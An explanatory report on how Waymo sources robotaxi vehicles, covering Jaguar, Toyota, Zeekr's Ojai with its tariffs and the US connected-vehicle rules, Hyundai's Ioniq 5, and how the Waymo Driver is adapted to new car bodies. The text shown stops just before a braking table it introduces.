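Waymo had prepared for the end of I-PACE production by building up a stock of the cars. It planned to equip the last 2,000 or so between May 2025 and the end of 2026, or about 100 a month. Buying early let Waymo keep expanding its fleet after Jaguar had closed the line, but some cars might sit unused for more than a year after Waymo paid for them. Waymo could also no longer order a new I-PACE to replace one wrecked in a crash.

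In 2021, former Waymo staff complained that the company could not equip cars fast enough. By 2025 it had the opposite problem of too few cars to equip. Waymo expected its Mesa plant to eventually equip tens of thousands of vehicles a year. Even at 10,000 a year, the plant would have used up the remaining Jaguars in about ten weeks.

In early 2026 S&P Global put Waymo's fleet at about 2,500 cars, mostly I-PACEs, and said its size limited Waymo's service. It concluded that the end of I-PACE production made new suppliers necessary. Waymo had already chosen Zeekr in 2021 and announced an agreement with Hyundai in October 2024, three months after Jaguar confirmed when production would end. By September 2026 the fleet had reached about 4,000 cars, which Waymo probably could not have managed with Jaguars alone.

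### How to read the bZ4X announcement

Waymo's earlier deals give some reason to expect that the bZ4X will reach the road. When Waymo and a carmaker named an existing model, as they did with the Pacifica and the I-PACE, passengers eventually rode in it. The agreements with Renault-Nissan and Volvo named no existing model and brought no cars. Toyota's partnership looked much like those two in April 2025, when both companies were still calling it a "potential collaboration" (George, 2025, *Toyota And Google's Waymo May Build An Autonomous Car Platform Together*). It now has a car and a factory, so it belongs with the Pacifica and I-PACE deals.

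However, a named car and factory are poor evidence of how many vehicles Waymo will buy. Fiat Chrysler and Jaguar were already mass-producing their models, and Waymo still took only about 5 percent of the vehicles in the two announcements. Toyota has published neither a maximum nor a minimum for the bZ4X. Given the experience of 2018, an "up to" figure would add little, and a minimum purchase with delivery dates would be much more useful.

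The dates are also uncertain. The I-PACE carried its first public riders more than a year after Jaguar's target of 2020, and Waymo opened its driverless Phoenix service to the public almost two years after Krafcik's target. A similar delay would move the bZ4X's first operations in Japan from 2027 to 2028 or 2029.

There are two better reasons to expect more from Toyota than from the deals of 2018. Waymo now runs a large driverless business and can use thousands of cars, at least in the United States, whereas in 2018 it was still trying to operate without a driver. Toyota also plans to install Waymo's equipment in the factory where it builds the car, which could avoid the slow work of taking finished vehicles apart. Neither company has yet shown how quickly factory installation will go.

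For now, the number of vehicles delivered is the most useful figure to watch. In May 2018, the best guide to the Pacifica's future was the 600 minivans already delivered, a figure Fiat Chrysler mentioned near the end of its press release. Toyota has not yet reported delivering any bZ4X robotaxis.

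## What is the Ojai, and can Waymo keep importing it from China?

The Ojai (pronounced "oh hi") is an electric van that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds for Waymo. Waymo can keep importing it for now because US rules on Chinese cars restrict wireless connections and self-driving software, and Waymo adds both after the van reaches Arizona. The import duty is more than the value of the van. Congress may vote in December 2026 on a bill that could stop the imports.

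### From a Swedish design to public rides

Waymo announced its partnership with Geely on December 28, 2021. Waymo had adapted its Pacificas and I-PACEs from cars for private buyers, but it wanted the new vehicle to be designed as a robotaxi. A Geely subsidiary in Gothenburg, Sweden, developed it. Photographers spotted a prototype in winter tests there in March 2022, and Zeekr showed a concept version that November. Zeekr began building the base vehicles in Ningbo in December 2024.

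Waymo first called the van the Zeekr RT. In January 2026, the company renamed it the Ojai, after a small city in California, because few Americans know the Zeekr brand.

Waymo's employees began taking driverless rides in the van in February 2026, in San Francisco and Los Angeles. On May 28, Waymo announced that selected members of the public would start riding in those two cities and Phoenix. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy New Ojai Robotaxi to Expand Public Rides*, the first rides were free so that Waymo could gather feedback. Bloomberg also noted that Waymo was starting in places with good weather and well-tested traffic conditions. Waymo had recently suspended service in several cities after some of its cars drove into flooded roads.

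Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders in the three cities in August. Passengers could not request one at the time. Electrek reported that the app might match them with an Ojai if one was nearby, and that Waymo would eventually let them choose between the van and the I-PACE. Waymo launched its San Diego service in September with only Ojais, and since October it has also assigned them to some riders in its other cities.

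### The vehicle

The Ojai is about the size of an I-PACE but has a higher ceiling, a flat floor and a low step. Its side doors slide, and there is no pillar between the front and rear doors, so the opening is wide. These features should help people who have luggage or a stroller, or who find it hard to climb into an SUV.

The Ojai carries four passengers, three in the back and one in front, because riders aren't allowed in the driver's seat. The van gives riders more room than an I-PACE robotaxi but can't take larger groups, since the I-PACE also carries four.

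Zeekr's certification documents list a 93 kWh battery and a single 200 kW (268 hp) rear motor. Nobody has published an official range. The battery holds about a quarter more energy than the ordinary bZ4X's, so the same sensors and computer would use a smaller share of its charge each hour.

Waymo and much of the press call the Ojai purpose-built, which is partly true. It shares a platform with the Mix, a closely related family van that Zeekr sells to private buyers in China. Sharing a platform probably helps Waymo, because parts made for both vans should be cheaper than parts made for a few thousand robotaxis. According to Bloomberg, Waymo believes a more specialized vehicle improves both the economics of the service and the ride.

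The Ojai also has to meet American safety standards, which Zeekr's cars for sale in China never had to meet. In February 2025 Zeekr issued three recalls for the same van because it did not meet those standards. The repairs included adding a stop to the passenger seat's rail and updating software.

### How many have arrived

Forbes reported in August 2026 that more than 3,200 of the vans had entered the United States since 2024, over 2,600 of them that year. 快科技's *关税高达127.5%也划算！谷歌Waymo自动驾驶公司已买3200辆中国汽车* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news outlet, traces the count to shipping records collected by the research company ImportGenius, not to Waymo. The records do not name Waymo as the recipient, but Zeekr has no other partner in the United States, so it is hard to see who else would have ordered the vans. The article also says that people in the industry had expected the tariff to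 limit Waymo to 1,000 vans at most.

Waymo plans to have imported 5,100 vans by the end of 2026, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026), which credits the New York Post. The plan is believable because it requires no increase in pace. Waymo imported 2,600 vans in the first seven months of the year, or about 370 a month. Five more months at that rate would bring the total to just under 5,100.

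In early August, Waymo said "more than 100" Ojais were carrying passengers, about 3 percent of those imported. Gizmodo cited an Electrek report of more than 600 finished Ojais parked outside the Arizona plant, and AutoTechInsight's *Waymo imports more than 3,200 Zeekr-built Ojai robo-taxis despite 102.5% tariffs* mentioned over 500. The remaining 2,500 or so vans were in testing, waiting for their equipment or in storage. Waymo has since opened the Ojai to many more riders, so the number in service must have risen considerably.

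Waymo built up a similar stock of I-PACEs before Jaguar's production ended. It may have another reason to stockpile Ojais, since no new tariff or import ban would apply to vans already in Arizona.

### What an Ojai costs

Most published cost estimates come from the same Forbes report. Carscoops' *Google’s Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* summarizes it and puts the van's declared import value at around $38,000, close to its $39,000 price in China. To that it adds the tariff and about $25,000 for Waymo's hardware and software.

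The sources disagree about the tariff. Carscoops gives 127.5 percent, while AutoTechInsight and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) give 102.5 percent. The lower figure is probably out of date. In 2024 the United States raised a special duty on Chinese electric cars to 100 percent, on top of the ordinary 2.5 percent for imported cars. In April 2025 President Trump added another 25 percent on imported cars, which brings the total to 127.5 percent.

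Customs adds these rates together and applies the sum to the declared value. For a van declared at $38,000, the two versions work out like this:

| | At 102.5% | At 127.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Declared value | $38,000 | $38,000 |
| Import duty | $38,950 | $48,450 |
| Van after duty | $76,950 | $86,450 |
| Waymo's equipment (estimate) | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | $101,950 | $111,450 |

Both totals fall within the $98,000 to $115,000 range that Herger gives for a finished Ojai, though he does not name the source of that estimate or list what it includes. The $25,000 for equipment is also an outside estimate, and according to CleanTechnica it leaves out installation. The table's totals also exclude shipping and the years of engineering behind the van, so Waymo's full cost is higher.

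The Ojai is probably cheaper than the I-PACE, but this comparison is less certain, and nobody outside Waymo can say how big the difference is. Carscoops and Herger both put a Jaguar robotaxi at about $200,000 or more, again without a breakdown, while Morgan Stanley's 2024 estimate for a finished Waymo car was only "over $120,000". Each Ojai would save Waymo almost $90,000 if the I-PACE cost $200,000, but less than $10,000 if it cost $120,000, and installation costs could erase that smaller saving.

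At the higher rate, the duty on 5,100 vans would be about $250 million. A private buyer would be unlikely to pay $86,000 for a $38,000 van, but a robotaxi company can spread the duty over many fares. If an Ojai makes 24 trips a day, roughly what Waymo's cars averaged in the spring of 2025, and lasts five years, it would complete about 44,000 trips, and the duty would add around $1.10 to the cost of each. That is a real but bearable disadvantage against a rival with American-built cars.

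Installing the equipment in Arizona also reduces the duty. If Zeekr installed $25,000 worth of sensors and computers in Ningbo, the van's declared value would rise by that amount and the duty would rise by up to $32,000.

### What the connected-vehicle rule covers

Tariffs make the Ojai expensive, but the connected-vehicle rule could keep it out of the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published the rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and it took effect on March 17. The bureau wants to prevent companies under Chinese or Russian control from collecting data from cars on American roads or operating them remotely.

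The rule's full text is in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. (ICTS stands for information and communications technology and services.) The rule defines a connected vehicle as any road vehicle of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kilograms) that can communicate wirelessly with a network or another device, a definition that covers almost every new car.

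The only parts the rule restricts in such a car are those that let the car send, receive or process radio signals above 450 megahertz, such as cellular modems, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules, and external antennas. Lidar, radar and cameras are exempt, as are satellite navigation receivers, which only receive signals.

The rule restricts software that runs those connections or an automated driving system. It defines such a system as one that can do all of the driving for a sustained period, even if only in certain places. That definition covers the Waymo Driver but not Level 2 driver assistance. The bureau exempted most open-source software and firmware, which is software written to control a particular piece of hardware. It also exempted components that existed before March 17, 2026, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control changes them afterward.

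The rule therefore does not cover a Chinese car's body, seats, motor or battery cells. It does not cover a Chinese lidar either, because for automated driving it bans only the software.

The rule contains three main prohibitions, which take effect at different times:

| Prohibited | From |
|---|---|
| Importing or selling finished connected cars that contain restricted software from companies under Chinese or Russian control | Model year 2027 |
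| Sales of connected cars by manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control, wherever the technology comes from | Model year 2027 |
| Importing restricted hardware from companies under Chinese or Russian control | Model year 2030, or January 1, 2029, for parts that belong to no model year |

A model year identifies a version of a car and does not match the calendar year. American dealers usually start selling a new model year in the second half of the previous calendar year, so the deadlines for model year 2027 already affect many cars on sale in December 2026.

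From model year 2027, manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control are also banned from offering commercial services with self-driving cars in the United States, so a Chinese robotaxi company could not get around the sales ban by keeping its cars and selling rides.

If a company's restricted software or hardware involves any foreign supplier, the company generally must file a declaration with the bureau at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. The company certifies in the declaration that none of the technology comes from a business under Chinese or Russian control and that it has checked its suppliers.

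### Why Waymo can import the Ojai

Waymo argues that the van arrives without anything the rule restricts. According to Bloomberg, the base vehicle enters the country "without any self-driving or connectivity technology". Waymo adds both in Mesa, using a driving system it developed in the United States.

The rule's definitions support this approach. A connected vehicle is "completed" only when it needs no more manufacturing, and fitting an automated driving system counts as manufacturing. The van is therefore unfinished when it arrives by ship in Los Angeles. Waymo, an American company, completes it, so the bureau would most likely consider Waymo the manufacturer.

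Two points are open to some dispute. First, Zeekr's van must contain software for its steering and brakes, which the Waymo Driver relies on to carry out its commands, and a strict official might ask whether that software helps run an automated driving system. The exemption for firmware probably covers it, but the answer could depend on how Zeekr designed the controls. Second, the definition of a sale doesn't clearly cover robotaxis. It includes supplying a new car for "commercial operations" at a price, but Waymo keeps its cars and charges only for rides.

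The rule has no exemption for contracts signed before 2030, although 快科技 offered this as another explanation, saying it protects the 2021 partnership. The deadlines depend on the vehicle's model year, regardless of when the contract was signed.

### Polestar and Volvo

Polestar, a Swedish maker of electric cars, is mostly owned by the holding company of Geely, the Chinese group that also makes the Ojai. Polestar has fared worse than Waymo. In June 2026 it said the Trump administration was forcing it to stop selling cars in the United States from model year 2027, according to *US Senate panel approves bill cracking down on the sale of Chinese*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

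The difference is who sells the finished car. Under the rule, a company counts as Chinese if a Chinese owner can decide important matters for it, wherever it has its headquarters. Polestar therefore counts as Chinese and may not sell connected cars in the United States, even if every modem and line of code in them is American. Zeekr has the same owner but sells no finished cars there. It supplies Waymo with an unfinished van, and for an American manufacturer the rule covers only where the restricted technology comes from.

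Polestar could not copy Waymo by leaving out the modem, because its customers expect navigation updates and a phone app. Any connection that provided these would make the car a connected vehicle again, with Polestar as its manufacturer.

A company that fails the test can apply for a specific authorization, which permits a transaction that the rule would otherwise prohibit. It has to disclose who ultimately owns the businesses involved, explain what the technology does and show how it would limit the Chinese or Russian government's access. The bureau aims to decide within 90 days, can attach conditions and can withdraw the permission at any time.

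Volvo Cars, Polestar's sister brand, announced in May 2026 that it had received authorization to keep selling in the United States, though it still has to meet the rule's requirements. The bureau doesn't publish these decisions, so outsiders cannot see why it treated the two brands differently or check whether Waymo has an authorization for the Ojai. Waymo's argument about the stripped van does not depend on having an authorization.

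### The case against Chinese cars

Senators Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, have led the campaign for tougher restrictions. Moreno has warned that a hostile government could remotely take over a car's steering, brakes and accelerator. Slotkin called Chinese cars a "driving spy machine on wheels" and said their data goes back to Beijing (Cappelletti and Tang, 2026, *Senate punts bill to permanently ban Chinese cars until after midterm elections*).

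Waymo has a good answer to both warnings. Zeekr's part of the van has no modem, so it can't receive commands from China or send recordings there. The cameras, the computer and the connection to the outside world are Waymo's. But this protection depends on how thoroughly Waymo checks what Zeekr delivers, which the public can't see.

The senators also make an economic case, which removing a modem would not address. Moreno has spoken of the "complete destruction of our industrial base", and other lawmakers object that state subsidies let Chinese carmakers sell cheaply. Every Ojai is an order that an American factory did not get. But Waymo pays about $86,000 for each van after duty, so a subsidized price is hardly why American carmakers are losing its business.

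Moreno has a more practical concern, that owners could be left without spare parts if a Chinese carmaker failed. Waymo could face the same shortage if Zeekr failed or if a ban stopped it from importing parts, and it would have several thousand vans needing repairs for years.

### The bill in Congress

Moreno and Slotkin's bill, the Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026, would turn the Commerce Department's rule into law and make it stricter. The department could then no longer amend or repeal the rule without Congress. According to *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026), the bill would add Iran and North Korea to the countries covered and could bar any carmaker that is more than 15 percent Chinese-owned.

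The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote on July 22, 2026. Most of the debate was about companies other than Waymo. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, pointed out that Mercedes-Benz would fail the ownership test because Chinese investors own nearly 20 percent of it. He proposed a more flexible test but withdrew it. Moreno replied that the ownership test would not apply until 2030 and that companies could seek waivers, according to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026).

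Senator Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, wanted to replace the bill's definition of restricted hardware with the narrower one in the existing rule. The committee rejected the change 19 to 9. Cruz supported it because he thought the bill's wording could affect foreign batteries and add about $5,000 to the cost of a car.

The sponsors tried to get the bill through the full Senate in late September, while China's president, Xi Jinping, was in Washington. Cappelletti and Tang reported that, according to Slotkin, nearly every senator was ready to support it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, held out over Mercedes-Benz, and the Senate postponed the bill until after the November elections.

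The bill has now come back, and Claims Journal's *Bill to Ban Chinese Cars Headed for Vote Next Week, Moreno Says* (2026) reports that Moreno expects a vote in the week of December 7. On December 3, he and Slotkin announced an agreement with Representatives John Moolenaar and Debbie Dingell, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). Neither chamber has passed the bill yet, but passage is much more likely than it was in September because sponsors from both parties and both chambers now agree.

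For Waymo, the outcome depends largely on who counts as the Ojai's manufacturer under the final text. Roll Call described the committee's version as a ban on importing, selling and operating vehicles made by companies from countries such as China. If Zeekr counts as the manufacturer, Waymo could no longer comply by leaving out the modem. If Congress keeps the existing rule's principle that installing the driving system completes the car, Waymo might still qualify as the manufacturer. Even then, the broader definition of hardware could cover the Ojai's Chinese battery.

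In July Moreno said that the supply-chain provisions, like the ownership test, would take effect in 2030. If that date also applies to the Ojai, Waymo could import about 13,000 more vans over three years at the present rate. An earlier date would limit it to the vans already in the country, and a ban on operation could keep Waymo from using even those unless the law exempts existing vehicles.

Waymo may already be preparing to do without Zeekr. The Standard reported that Moreno told the committee Waymo had been talking with Geely about vehicles from China but "has committed to looking at a Detroit-based manufacturer" for later ones. By his account, Waymo committed only to looking, not to placing an order, and it has not announced a vehicle from a Detroit carmaker since then.

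## What will the Hyundai Ioniq 5 add?

The Ioniq 5 is the only one of Waymo's five vehicle platforms that a carmaker assembles in the United States. It should give Waymo a large supply that doesn't depend on Chinese imports. Hyundai's chief executive has spoken of tens of thousands of cars, but neither company has published an order. Waymo is still testing the model, and Hyundai plans to deliver the first cars meant for passenger service in December 2026.

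### The agreement and its timetable

In September 2024, news came out that Waymo and Hyundai were in talks. In *Waymo And Hyundai May Team Up For Next-Gen Robotaxis*, Kothari (2024) linked the talks to American tariffs on Chinese-made cars, since Waymo was planning to use Zeekr's vans. The following month, the companies announced a multi-year partnership. Hyundai would assemble the electric Ioniq 5 SUV at the Metaplant, its new factory in Georgia, and modify it for autonomous use with backup hardware and power doors. Waymo's sixth-generation Driver would be installed afterward.

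Waymo was the first large customer announced for the factory, according to AJC, an Atlanta newspaper. Waymo had only about 700 vehicles at the time, and the companies didn't disclose how many cars it would buy or at what price. José Muñoz, who then ran Hyundai's North American business and is now Hyundai's chief executive, said the factory was ready to set aside "a significant number of vehicles" for Waymo.

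The timetable was loose enough that the companies have kept to it so far:

| Step | Plan of October 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First road tests | By late 2025 | Began in November 2025 |
| Software drives, with a specialist on board | No date | Began by July 2026 |
| Delivery of cars for passenger service | No date | Due in December 2026 |
| Public rides | "In the years to follow" | None yet |

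In the first tests, which InsideEVs reported from San Francisco, people drove the cars. Manual drives let engineers check what the sensors detect from their new positions before the software controls the car. Waymo said in its July 8 update, *From the road* (2026), that it had begun letting the software drive with a specialist present.

Waymo called its Ioniq 5s a "growing fleet" in July but did not say how many it had or where it was running the new tests. In its updates through late October, Waymo announced new service areas and a silver version of the Ojai, but no Ioniq 5 rides.

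Waymo's employees took their first driverless rides in the Ojai van 19 months after testing began, and all riders in three cities could use it after 25 months. At the same pace, the Ioniq 5 would reach those stages around June and December 2027. It could get there sooner because the sixth-generation Driver, which was new when Waymo began testing the Ojai, now carries passengers every day.

### Where "tens of thousands" comes from

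The figure comes from a single public appearance. At an event in San Jose, California, in September 2026, Muñoz said Hyundai would build "tens of thousands" of Ioniq 5 robotaxis in Georgia for Waymo. InsideEVs reported the remark, and Popa repeated it with credit. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) used it again in October, citing the same report.

Muñoz runs Hyundai, so his remark is much better evidence than a rumor. But he made it at an event, and the reports give no period for it, so it could mean 20,000 cars over ten years or 90,000 over three. Hyundai's written summary of its plans for investors on August 26 gave a delivery date for the Waymo cars but no volume.

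A more precise number had appeared in February, when Electrek's *Hyundai is reportedly looking to supply Waymo with 50,000 IONIQ 5* (2026) relayed a report by Gasgoo, a Chinese car-industry news service, of an order for 50,000 cars by 2028, worth roughly $2.5 billion. S&P Global published the same figures two days later, also saying that Hyundai was "reportedly" planning the deal. Neither Hyundai nor Waymo has confirmed them. The dollar value isn't separate evidence, because it is 50,000 cars multiplied by an estimated price of $50,000.

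Hyundai could build the 50,000 cars. Spread over 2027 and 2028, the order would come to 25,000 a year, about 2.5 percent of Hyundai's US sales at the pace of early 2026. Hyundai (2025) also announced a $2.7 billion expansion of the Georgia plant to add capacity for 200,000 vehicles a year by 2028, although it had not installed that capacity by August 2026. Waymo would have the harder job of equipping about 100 Ioniq 5s every working day, in addition to its Ojais, and finding enough riders to keep them busy.

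### When the first cars will arrive

Muñoz has given different accounts of when deliveries start. In August Hyundai promised them for the fourth quarter. On October 1, the first day of that quarter, he told reporters in New York that deliveries had begun "this quarter", according to the South Korean report *호세 무뇨스 현대차 "웨이모에 로보택시 인도 시작⋯자율주행 선구자 될 것"* (최, 2026). But on November 17, at an event held by the news outlet Semafor, he said Hyundai would supply the cars in December, according to another Korean report, *호세 무뇨스 현대차 CEO “웨이모에 아이오닉 5 내달 공급…해외 수출도”* (김, 2026).

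In October, Muñoz may have meant that deliveries would start during the quarter, and the translation may have dropped the future tense. He may also have been counting test cars. December is the better date to use because it is later and more specific. Neither company has announced that the cars have arrived.

At the November event, Muñoz said Hyundai would export some of the robotaxis, in considerable volume. Hyundai had already told investors that the cars would allow robotaxi services to expand abroad as early as 2027, but it did not name a country. Waymo is preparing services in Toronto and Madrid, where people drive on the right, as in the United States, so a car built in Georgia might suit either city.

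The main claims about the deal have very different support:

| Claim | Origin | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|
| "Significant volume over multiple years" | Joint announcement, October 2024 | Both companies |
| "Tens of thousands" of cars | Muñoz, September 2026 | Hyundai only |
| 50,000 cars by 2028 | Gasgoo, relayed by Electrek | Neither |
| About $2.5 billion | Gasgoo, relayed by Electrek | Neither |
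| First deliveries in December 2026 | Muñoz, November 2026 | Hyundai only |
| Use abroad as early as 2027 | Hyundai, August 2026 | Hyundai only |

### What assembly in Georgia changes

Waymo pays no import duty on an Ioniq 5 for its American fleet, because the finished car never crosses a border. If the reported price of $50,000 is right, an Ioniq 5 costs Waymo about $12,000 more than an Ojai before the Ojai's import duty, but about $36,000 less once that duty is included. On 10,000 cars, the saving would be roughly $360 million. CleanTechnica argues that the cost of each car matters little to a company building a few hundred robotaxis but becomes a large part of its spending at tens of thousands.

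The comparison is rough because the $50,000 is an outside estimate and may not include the backup systems and power doors. The cost of a finished car is even less certain. Popa cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of about $125,000 for a complete Ojai. The van, duty and equipment add up to about $111,000, possibly because the bank's figure also includes installation. There is no comparable published estimate for the Ioniq 5.

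Hyundai is South Korean, so Waymo also avoids the question of whether a Chinese company counts as the car's manufacturer. If Congress stopped imports of the Ojai, Waymo could keep adding Ioniq 5s to its U.S. fleet. Hyundai would still have to keep restricted Chinese modems and software out of its cars under the connected-vehicle rule.

A car assembled in Georgia can still contain many foreign parts. Hyundai says it builds the Waymo cars with a local supply chain, but its target for North America as a whole is to buy 80 percent of parts locally by 2030, up from an earlier target of 60 percent. The United States charges duty on many imported car parts, and the companies haven't said how many the robotaxis contain or who bears the cost. For example, if a car contained $10,000 worth of imported parts, a 25 percent duty would add $2,500, a small fraction of the roughly $48,000 that Waymo pays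 on each Ojai.

Ioniq 5s assembled at the Georgia factory still have to travel about 2,000 miles to Arizona for integration, presumably at the Mesa plant. Waymo said in October that Mesa was increasing production of the new Ojai, so the two models will probably have to share the plant.

### Why Hyundai wants the business

Hyundai built the Georgia plant for electric cars and now needs more buyers for them. The United States has ended its tax credit for electric cars and its fuel-economy rules, and several carmakers have written off large investments as a result. Popa reports that Hyundai changed its plans for the plant to include more hybrids and fewer electric cars. Muñoz said that while rivals wrote down their assets, Hyundai chose to "make the most out of our assets". A steady order from Waymo would keep part of the plant busy even if private demand stayed weak.

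In August he also told reporters that the worldwide slump in electric-car demand was over and that supplying robotaxis to Waymo was helping to end it (설, 2026, *무뇨스 현대차 사장 "전기차 캐즘 끝났다…지역별 속도 차이일 뿐"*). The Ioniq 5 itself is selling well enough, with US sales up 9 percent in the first half of 2026.

Those private sales help Waymo because they give Hyundai a reason to keep building the car, a reason Jaguar lacked with the I-PACE. But the model has been on sale since 2021, so Hyundai could well replace it before building tens of thousands for Waymo. A redesigned car would need new testing.

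Muñoz has reason to describe the business as favorably as he can. Hyundai's operating profit fell 17.7 percent in the first nine months of 2026, and in late November its shares were about 68 percent below their June peak, according to *Motional's CES self-driving demo crucial to reviving market confidence* (Lee, 2026). In September Muñoz said that building robotaxis was already profitable. The source of that profit is unclear, since he later said Hyundai would not supply Waymo until December.

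### What Motional shows about the car

Hyundai's Motional chose the Ioniq 5 well before Waymo did, and unveiled its robotaxi version of the car in 2021. Motional planned to launch a fully driverless service with it on Lyft's ride-hailing network, then use the car in several American cities.

Motional's robotaxi service took five years to launch and opened on a different network. Motional began tests with Uber in Las Vegas in 2022, with safety monitors in the cars, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026). It started taking passengers in Ioniq 5s through Uber in March 2026 and removed the monitors for its commercial launch in December. The launch had only a handful of cars, according to Dnistran in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*.

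Those few cars are good evidence that Hyundai can supply an Ioniq 5 fit for Level 4, but much weaker evidence about Waymo's version, which has a different computer, sensors and software. Waymo still has to make its own safety case. The long delay is only weak evidence against the car, because Motional also had to develop a driving system and find the money to continue. WardsAuto reports that Motional's other founding owner, the parts maker Aptiv, cut its stake from 50 to 15 percent in 2024. Hyundai's group put in about $1 billion that year.

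Through Motional, Hyundai also competes with Waymo, its own customer. Waymo already serves 24 square miles (62 square kilometers) of Las Vegas and the city's airport, so it and Motional will compete for some of the same passengers. Hyundai sells cars to both, and its foundry business was intended from the start to have several customers. S&P Global's *2024 CEO Investor Day* (2024) described a plan to supply several self-driving software companies, using what Hyundai had learned with Motional.

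Waymo is a much more valuable customer than Motional today, with about 4,000 robotaxis to Motional's handful, so Hyundai has little reason to favor Motional when it allocates cars. That could change as Hyundai develops its own driving software, Atria AI, which it wants to take from driver assistance to Level 4. Hyundai also plans to combine the data that Motional and its other companies collect. Motional is due to demonstrate its technology in January at CES, a trade show in Las Vegas, and Lee expects investors to judge Hyundai's self-driving strategy by the result. If Motional began to grow quickly, Waymo would be relying on a direct rival's owner for its American-built cars. Toyota could be an alternative supplier, but any bZ4Xs from Takaoka would be imports.

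## How can one driving system run on several different cars?

Waymo can move most of its software from one car model to another, but it has to redo the parts that depend on a car's shape, brakes and steering. According to Waymo (2020), the fifth-generation hardware would suit anything from a minivan to a heavy truck. But each generation of the Driver since the fourth has carried the public in only one model. If the Ioniq 5 enters service as planned, it will be the first Waymo robotaxi to share a generation of the Driver with another model.

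### What carries over

Many times a second, the Driver combines the sensor readings into a picture of the street, predicts what other road users will do, plans a path, and sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor. The prediction and most of the planning can stay the same in a new car, because a cyclist approaching a junction behaves much the same whichever model is nearby. The sensing and the final commands need the most new work.

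This division would be harder to keep if a single neural network, meaning software that learns from examples, turned camera images directly into steering commands. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues against that design because engineers struggle to find out why such a network made a mistake. Waymo uses a few large models and a separate safety system in the car, which checks every planned path against traffic laws and physical limits and can block it. The physical limits have to suit the car, since a turn that one car can make at 25 mph may be too sharp for a taller or heavier one.

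Waymo's detailed street maps carry over as well. A bZ4X in Tokyo could start with the maps Waymo has made with its I-PACEs there.

Much of the driving experience also carries over from one vehicle to another. Waymo (2024) argued that the Driver learns from the whole fleet, including cars with older hardware, and that this greatly reduces the miles needed to train and validate a new generation. The company expected the sixth generation to drive without a human "in about half the time", but didn't say compared with what. The Ojai made its first driverless trips 19 months after testing began.

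### From 40 sensors to 23

Each type of sensor makes up for weaknesses in the others. Cameras can read signs and the color of a traffic light, but glare, darkness and dirt make their images worse. Lidar supplies its own light, so it can measure shapes and distances at night. Radar measures an object's speed directly and works through rain, fog and dust. Waymo also installs microphones, which often pick up a siren before the emergency vehicle comes into view.

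Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* compares the two latest generations. It doesn't give the number of radars in the fifth, but the 42 percent drop it reports in the total implies six:

| | Fifth generation | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 23 |

Almost all of the reduction is in cameras. The new ones have 17 megapixels, two to three times as many as the 5- or 8-megapixel cameras that Waymo (2026) uses for comparison, so one camera can cover a wider view in the same detail. Each camera Waymo leaves out should save a housing, a cable, a cleaning device and a calibration step. Waymo has also moved more of the processing onto its own chips, which replace several separate components.

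Waymo removed only one lidar and apparently no radars, so any savings on these sensors must come mostly from cheaper units. Lidar has become cheaper as carmakers have begun fitting it to ordinary cars, and radar chips have become cheaper and more sensitive. Waymo has not published the sixth generation's price, but Waymo (2020) said the fifth generation's sensors cost half as much as the previous set.

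With fewer cameras, a broken or dirty one leaves a larger gap. Waymo relies on cleaning systems and overlapping coverage from lidar and radar to compensate. It also says the new sensors have greater range, though the published figures don't show this clearly. Waymo gives the sixth generation's range as up to 500 meters, but in 2020 it said the fifth generation's cameras could identify pedestrians and stop signs more than 500 meters away. The improvement may be in lidar and radar, or in bad weather.

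Neither Toyota nor Pappas says which generation of Waymo's driving system the bZ4X will use, but the dates of the last two generations support the guess that it will be the sixth. Waymo presented the fifth in March 2020 and the sixth in August 2024, so at the same interval a seventh would arrive around the beginning of 2029. The first bZ4Xs are due in 2027, but cars built a few years later could carry newer hardware.

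### Fitting the sensors to a new body

Waymo has to decide where each sensor can go on the new car. Cameras, lidar and radar need different fields of view, and their housings must not block one another. Waymo designed its fifth-generation units so that the same part could fit in several places on a vehicle, and it says it can rearrange the sixth generation's sensors for each platform.

A small change in a car's body can change its sensors' blind spots. Suppose a lidar sits 2 meters above the road, in the middle of a roof whose side edges are 1.6 meters high and 0.7 meters away. The roof would hide the ground for 2.8 meters beyond each edge. A child less than a meter tall, standing a meter from the edge, would be completely hidden from that lidar. If the roof were 10 centimeters wider on each side, the hidden strip would grow to 3.2 meters. Short-range sensors lower on the body have to cover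 that strip, so Waymo must choose their positions again for every model.

Waymo also has to prepare calibration for each new model. It measures the sensors on every car it builds, but it first has to learn how a new model's body moves on its suspension. If passengers and luggage lowered the back of a bZ4X by 3 centimeters, the car would tilt by about 0.6 degrees. A forward-facing camera would then point about a meter too high at a distance of 100 meters, and the software would have to correct for that.

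The computer also needs space. In earlier vehicles it filled the whole trunk, but Waymo made it smaller for the I-PACE and put it under the trunk floor, which left room for a folding wheelchair or golf clubs. Toyota and Waymo have to find a similar space with enough cooling in the bZ4X.

### How the car brakes and turns

The software needs an accurate model of how the car will respond to each command. A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. In the table below, one car slows by 8 meters per second every second and the other by 7. These are round numbers for hard braking on a dry road, not measurements of any Waymo vehicle.
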